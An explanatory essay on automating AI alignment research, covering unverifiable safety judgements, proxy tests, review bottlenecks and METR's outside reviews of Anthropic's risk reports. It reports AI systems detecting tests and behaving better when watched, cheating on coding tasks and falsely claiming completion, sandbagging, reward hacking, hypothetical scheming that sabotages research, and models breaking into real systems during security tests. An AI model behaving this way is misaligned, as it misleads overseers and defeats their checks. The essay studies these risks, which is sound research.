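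Some fuzzy tasks are easy to check. People can't easily explain what makes something a picture of a bus, but they rarely misidentify one. Bowkis and colleagues, at the UK government's AI Security Institute, worry about the fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong. They point out that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed, despite a lack of evidence, in the ether, a substance that supposedly carried light waves. Physicists eventually gave it up because of an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. Alignment researchers may not get the chance to correct their mistakes this way.

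### Measuring alignment indirectly

A capabilities researcher can train a model and check whether its score on a coding test has gone up, but an alignment researcher cannot safely give a powerful model the opportunity to cause serious harm to see whether it would. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note for the institute's alignment team, calls tasks like this "unsafe to verify".

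Researchers therefore rely on proxies, such as honesty tests, signs of deception in a model's internal computations, and experiments on weaker models. Chen and colleagues say that even the benchmarks their automated researchers did so well on are only proxies for how a model behaves in real use.

A proxy can mislead if the model detects the test. *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) cites Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview. The model mentioned being tested in about 1 percent of transcripts, but readings of its internal computations suggested that it detected the test in 29 percent. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signal of this, the model misbehaved modestly more often, so its ordinary test results had made it look somewhat safer than it was.

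The company must also combine its evidence into one judgement about whether a model is safe to use. In the plan that Bowkis and colleagues examine, people and copies of the current model work out how to align its successor, then estimate the probability that the successor is scheming. If the estimate is low enough, the successor joins the research and helps assess the next model. At first, people choose the goals and write the assessments. Later, AI agents do most of this too, and people act more like a funding body reviewing the results of its grants.

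Judging how much each proxy matters and combining the evidence are fuzzy tasks. In most sciences, later experiments expose mistakes, so a field can recover from poor judgement. But a mistake in a safety assessment might become apparent only after a company had deployed a misaligned AI, when the damage could be irreversible.

### How more research could bring false confidence

Bowkis and colleagues argue that this could happen even if none of the AI researchers tried to sabotage the work. Training an AI on human approval tends to remove the errors that people notice and leave those they don't. AI agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. Later, the agents' arguments might become too complex for anyone to follow. If agents also designed their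 own measures of alignment, a flaw in one measure would affect all the research that used it.

AI models already misreport their work. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 percent of the time, and in 29 percent of cases GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished. These false claims were easy to catch because the testers knew the tasks were impossible, but in open-ended alignment research nobody may know whether a task is possible.

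More research can increase confidence more than safety. Suppose that one proposed alignment method in 1,000 works, and that a test passes every method that works and 1 percent of those that don't. If a team tries ten methods, all ten will probably fail the test, and the team will know that it has no solution. If copies try 10,000 methods, about 110 will pass, but only 10 of them will work. The company will then have many apparent solutions, but one picked at random will have a 91 percent chance of not working.

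Trying ten times as many methods would not improve those odds. But a second test that was just as accurate and made its mistakes independently would reduce the false successes from about 100 to one. Of the 11 methods that passed both tests, 10 would work. So better tests could be worth much more than more researchers, although copies could also help invent those tests.

Bowkis and colleagues do not measure how common hidden errors would be, and AI agents might find some that people have missed. The argument is strongest for the last decisions before a company deploys a powerful model, because the company might not be able to correct a mistake made then.

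### Carlsmith's case for optimism

Carlsmith is more hopeful because he thinks people can evaluate much of alignment research reasonably well. He distinguishes three kinds of research by how people judge them. In "number-go-up" research, they mainly ask whether a clear measure has improved, as in Anthropic's experiments with automated researchers. In "normal science", they ask whether a hypothesis fits the data, what new predictions it makes and whether the mathematics is correct. In conceptual research, neither experiments nor proofs can settle most questions, so people have to rely on thinking about them.

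Carlsmith thinks much alignment research is normal science. An example would be an experiment on whether training a model to be honest about its mistakes also makes it honest about its goals. Scientists have a good record of evaluating such work, so he expects they could evaluate it when AI does it, though less easily than they could check a benchmark score. The record is much weaker in conceptual fields such as philosophy and futurism. Arguments about whether a superintelligent AI would keep its present values are mostly conceptual.

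Automating the experimental work could help with the conceptual work, because experiments can test methods of evaluation. For example, researchers could have two AI systems debate questions with known answers, and check whether listening to the debate helps people choose the right answer. Thousands of automated researchers could try many versions of this experiment. They could also study whether an AI that reasons honestly on questions people can check also reasons honestly on questions people can't.

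The disagreement with Bowkis and colleagues is largely about how far such results carry over. They object that nobody can directly measure an AI's performance on a task that nobody can evaluate. For instance, an AI could learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests but still be bad at designing a test that reveals dishonesty. Carlsmith accepts that there are limits, and finds it hard to see how AI help would let average crowd workers evaluate new research in string theory.

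But some of this can be tested. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving agents research problems that people solved after the agents' training data ends, so the answers are known but the agents haven't seen them. They also suggest using tasks that only experts can judge. If a method helped non-experts reach the same verdicts as experts, it might also help experts judge work beyond their own ability, though that would be an extrapolation.

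Commercial incentives may help, since companies that want AI to do biology or engineering also need to know when its work is good. Carlsmith warns that companies might solve this problem too late for alignment, after AI has begun to improve very quickly.

All of this becomes harder if the AI is scheming. It could fake or sabotage experiments, or hold back its best ideas, so researchers would need much stronger evidence before they trusted its work. Carlsmith thinks they should focus on preventing or detecting scheming, because trying to get safe, expert-level research from a schemer would be frightening.

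Carlsmith also lists more ordinary requirements, including time, computing power, money, staff, training data and a lot of tedious engineering. Data may be scarce because there are few examples of excellent alignment work for an AI to learn from and few experts to rate its attempts. Carlsmith has no clever solution to these problems and thinks companies have to do the work and, if necessary, slow down their capabilities research.

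### How much can people review?

If people must review every paper an AI writes, their reviewing speed limits how much the AI can speed up research. The earlier example of a 100-fold speedup assumed one hour of review per paper, which is probably too little for many alignment papers. A reviewer might have to read the code, repeat an experiment and look for other explanations of the result.

If writing a paper used to take *W* hours, reviewing it takes *R* hours and people review a share *f* of the papers, the maximum speedup is

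(W + R) / (f × R).

With *W* at 100 and *f* at 1, increasing the review from one hour to ten lowers the limit from about 100 to 11. If people then review only one paper in ten, the limit rises to 110, but the company needs some other reason to trust the nine that nobody reviewed.

Lermen calculates how much of the agents' output people could read. Ten thousand agents each writing 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) a second would produce about a trillion tokens a day. A thousand researchers reading full time would get through roughly 100 million words a day, a ten-thousandth as much. If the number of agents grew as fast as the world's supply of AI chips, the gap would increase about a hundredfold in four years.

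This exaggerates how much people need to read, because most of the output would be intermediate reasoning and abandoned attempts. A professor can examine a thesis without reading all of the student's notes, but the notes matter if the student might have invented the data. Agents do sometimes cheat, so their intermediate work matters too. People also become less careful after a system has been right several times in a row, so even a manageable number of papers might not get a proper review.

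### An outside check on Anthropic

Reviewers need more than reading time, as a recent attempt to check a safety assessment shows. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is 186 pages long. Its chapter on misalignment reaches an overall judgement by combining eight claims, several of which have their own sub-claims. One is that the company's models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities. Another is that the company has thought of enough of the ways things could go wrong. Weighing such claims against each other is a fuzzy task.

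In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026). Their best guess was also that the risk of catastrophe was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

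The reviewers needed information the public did not have. They saw Anthropic's internal version of the report, and examples missing from the public version led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They had no other special access and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have blocked or redacted the review but did neither.

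METR has had more access at other times. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR received internal materials and written answers and interviewed employees. Its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive private data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The October and November reviews covered different chapters, so we can't tell how much the extra access changed METR's conclusions.

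Anthropic has since made deeper access part of its plans. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that METR staff now have access similar to an employee's, and that evaluators need both expertise and independence, which includes owning no shares in the company. A Japanese news report, Akinai's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026), says that the team has six people and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of the team's risk analysis.

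Anthropic can still remove confidential details on the grounds that they could help other developers move faster, as it did in METR's November study of AI's effect on Anthropic's research. METR may disclose that details were removed and whether its conclusions depend on them, but readers then have to trust METR's judgement. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that such trust is a poor basis for safety standards. There are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI, and she finds companies' claims too imprecise to verify. She wants outside investigators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can, so that other scientists can judge both the companies and the investigators.

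Reviewers also need tests hard enough to find a model's limits. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not set an upper limit on the model's abilities from the results. It relied partly on other information to conclude that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. The October reviewers were confident mainly because the models' abilities were limited, so a lack of harder tests would soon undermine this kind of reassurance.

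### Are institutions the main bottleneck?

*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that structural barriers hold back automated alignment research more than a lack of intelligence does. It criticises what it calls the "big" claim, that alignment research will speed up as AI becomes more capable and more dangerous. Some forecasters have concluded from this claim that most alignment work will happen in a critical period of 6 to 12 months. The paper argues that progress depends on building institutional capacity.

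METR's experience partly supports this. A more intelligent model might have helped METR's staff read the risk report faster, but they still would have needed an agreement between the two organisations to see Anthropic's records. METR's reviews of the July models appeared about 14 and 16 weeks after the date they covered. Such delays would use up at least a quarter of a 12-month critical period and more than half of a 6-month one.

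Institutions also decide what happens after a review. If copies find a serious flaw a week before a planned release, somebody needs the authority to delay the release and a reason to do so, and extra copies would provide neither.

Intelligence is still part of the bottleneck, though. METR found that Mythos 5 made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on in an open-ended research task. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested also failed because they lacked judgement, which better institutions would not have given them. As models improve, institutions will probably account for more of the delay, because people cannot create trust, legal agreements and experienced review teams as quickly as a company can start new copies of a model.

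### Can copies review each other?

The obvious answer to a shortage of reviewers is to use AI for reviewing too. Anthropic has done this on a scale that people could not match. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given them access.

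After finding the fourth case, the company searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. Claude found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. A person spending one minute on each of the 9.2 million transcripts would have needed about 77 working years.

An earlier search shows how such a review can fail. Anthropic first used AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts, and they missed a set in which the models also had internet access. Anthropic discovered the gap only while assembling transcripts for METR. The missing set contained the fourth incident, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026. In March, METR (2026) had based some of its confidence in Opus 4.6 on weeks of public use without a major incident. The January incident does not contradict METR's statement,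 because it happened in a test, but Anthropic did not find it until August.

AI reviewers also raise false alarms. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* describes a study in which AI auditors caught about 98 percent of reward hacking but raised roughly three false alarms for every two real catches. They caught only 71 to 81 percent of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), and all of the sandbagging examples were artificial.

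AI review can be useful even if it raises false alarms. Suppose 100 of 10,000 papers contain a serious error, and an AI reviewer flags 98 of these along with 5 percent of the sound papers. People would read 593 papers instead of 10,000, so they could keep up with about 17 times as much research, and two flawed papers would get through. If the AI caught only 71 of the flawed papers and raised as many false alarms, people would read 566 papers and 29 flawed ones would get through. A lighter workload for human reviewers can therefore mean that the AI is missing errors.

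Before a company can rely on AI reviewers, it needs to know how many errors they miss. It could test this by planting errors in papers and counting how many the reviewers find. Bowkis and colleagues propose a version in which one team has an agent hide mistakes in a set of papers and another team tries to catch them with AI help. The planted errors should include subtle mistakes of judgement as well as broken code, since a reviewer that is excellent at finding one kind could be poor at finding the other.

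The reviewers should also fail in different ways from the researchers, but copies of the same model often won't. Anthropic's *Risk Report* includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. Claude can point out a weak argument or a calculation error, which people can then check for themselves. But Claude's approval is poor evidence that Claude is safe, because a scheming model would probably approve the assessment too.

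Another approach is to divide a difficult judgement into smaller ones that people can check. In a debate, for example, two AI systems argue until their dispute comes down to a single point, which a person decides. This works well if the smaller question is easy, but experts may still disagree about whether an experiment on a small model is good evidence about a large one. A safety assessment draws on many uncertain pieces of evidence that depend on each other, and Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing methods have no good way to combine the answers. *Automation collapse* also argues that if companies validate automated alignment research by testing it, people will still have to establish that it is safe.

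People could also check a random sample of the papers the AI reviewers approved. If they examined 300 and found no serious errors, they could be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 1 percent of the approved papers contained a serious error they could recognise. At an hour per paper, that would take 300 hours, whether the copies had produced ten thousand papers or ten million. But the check would miss any errors they could not recognise.
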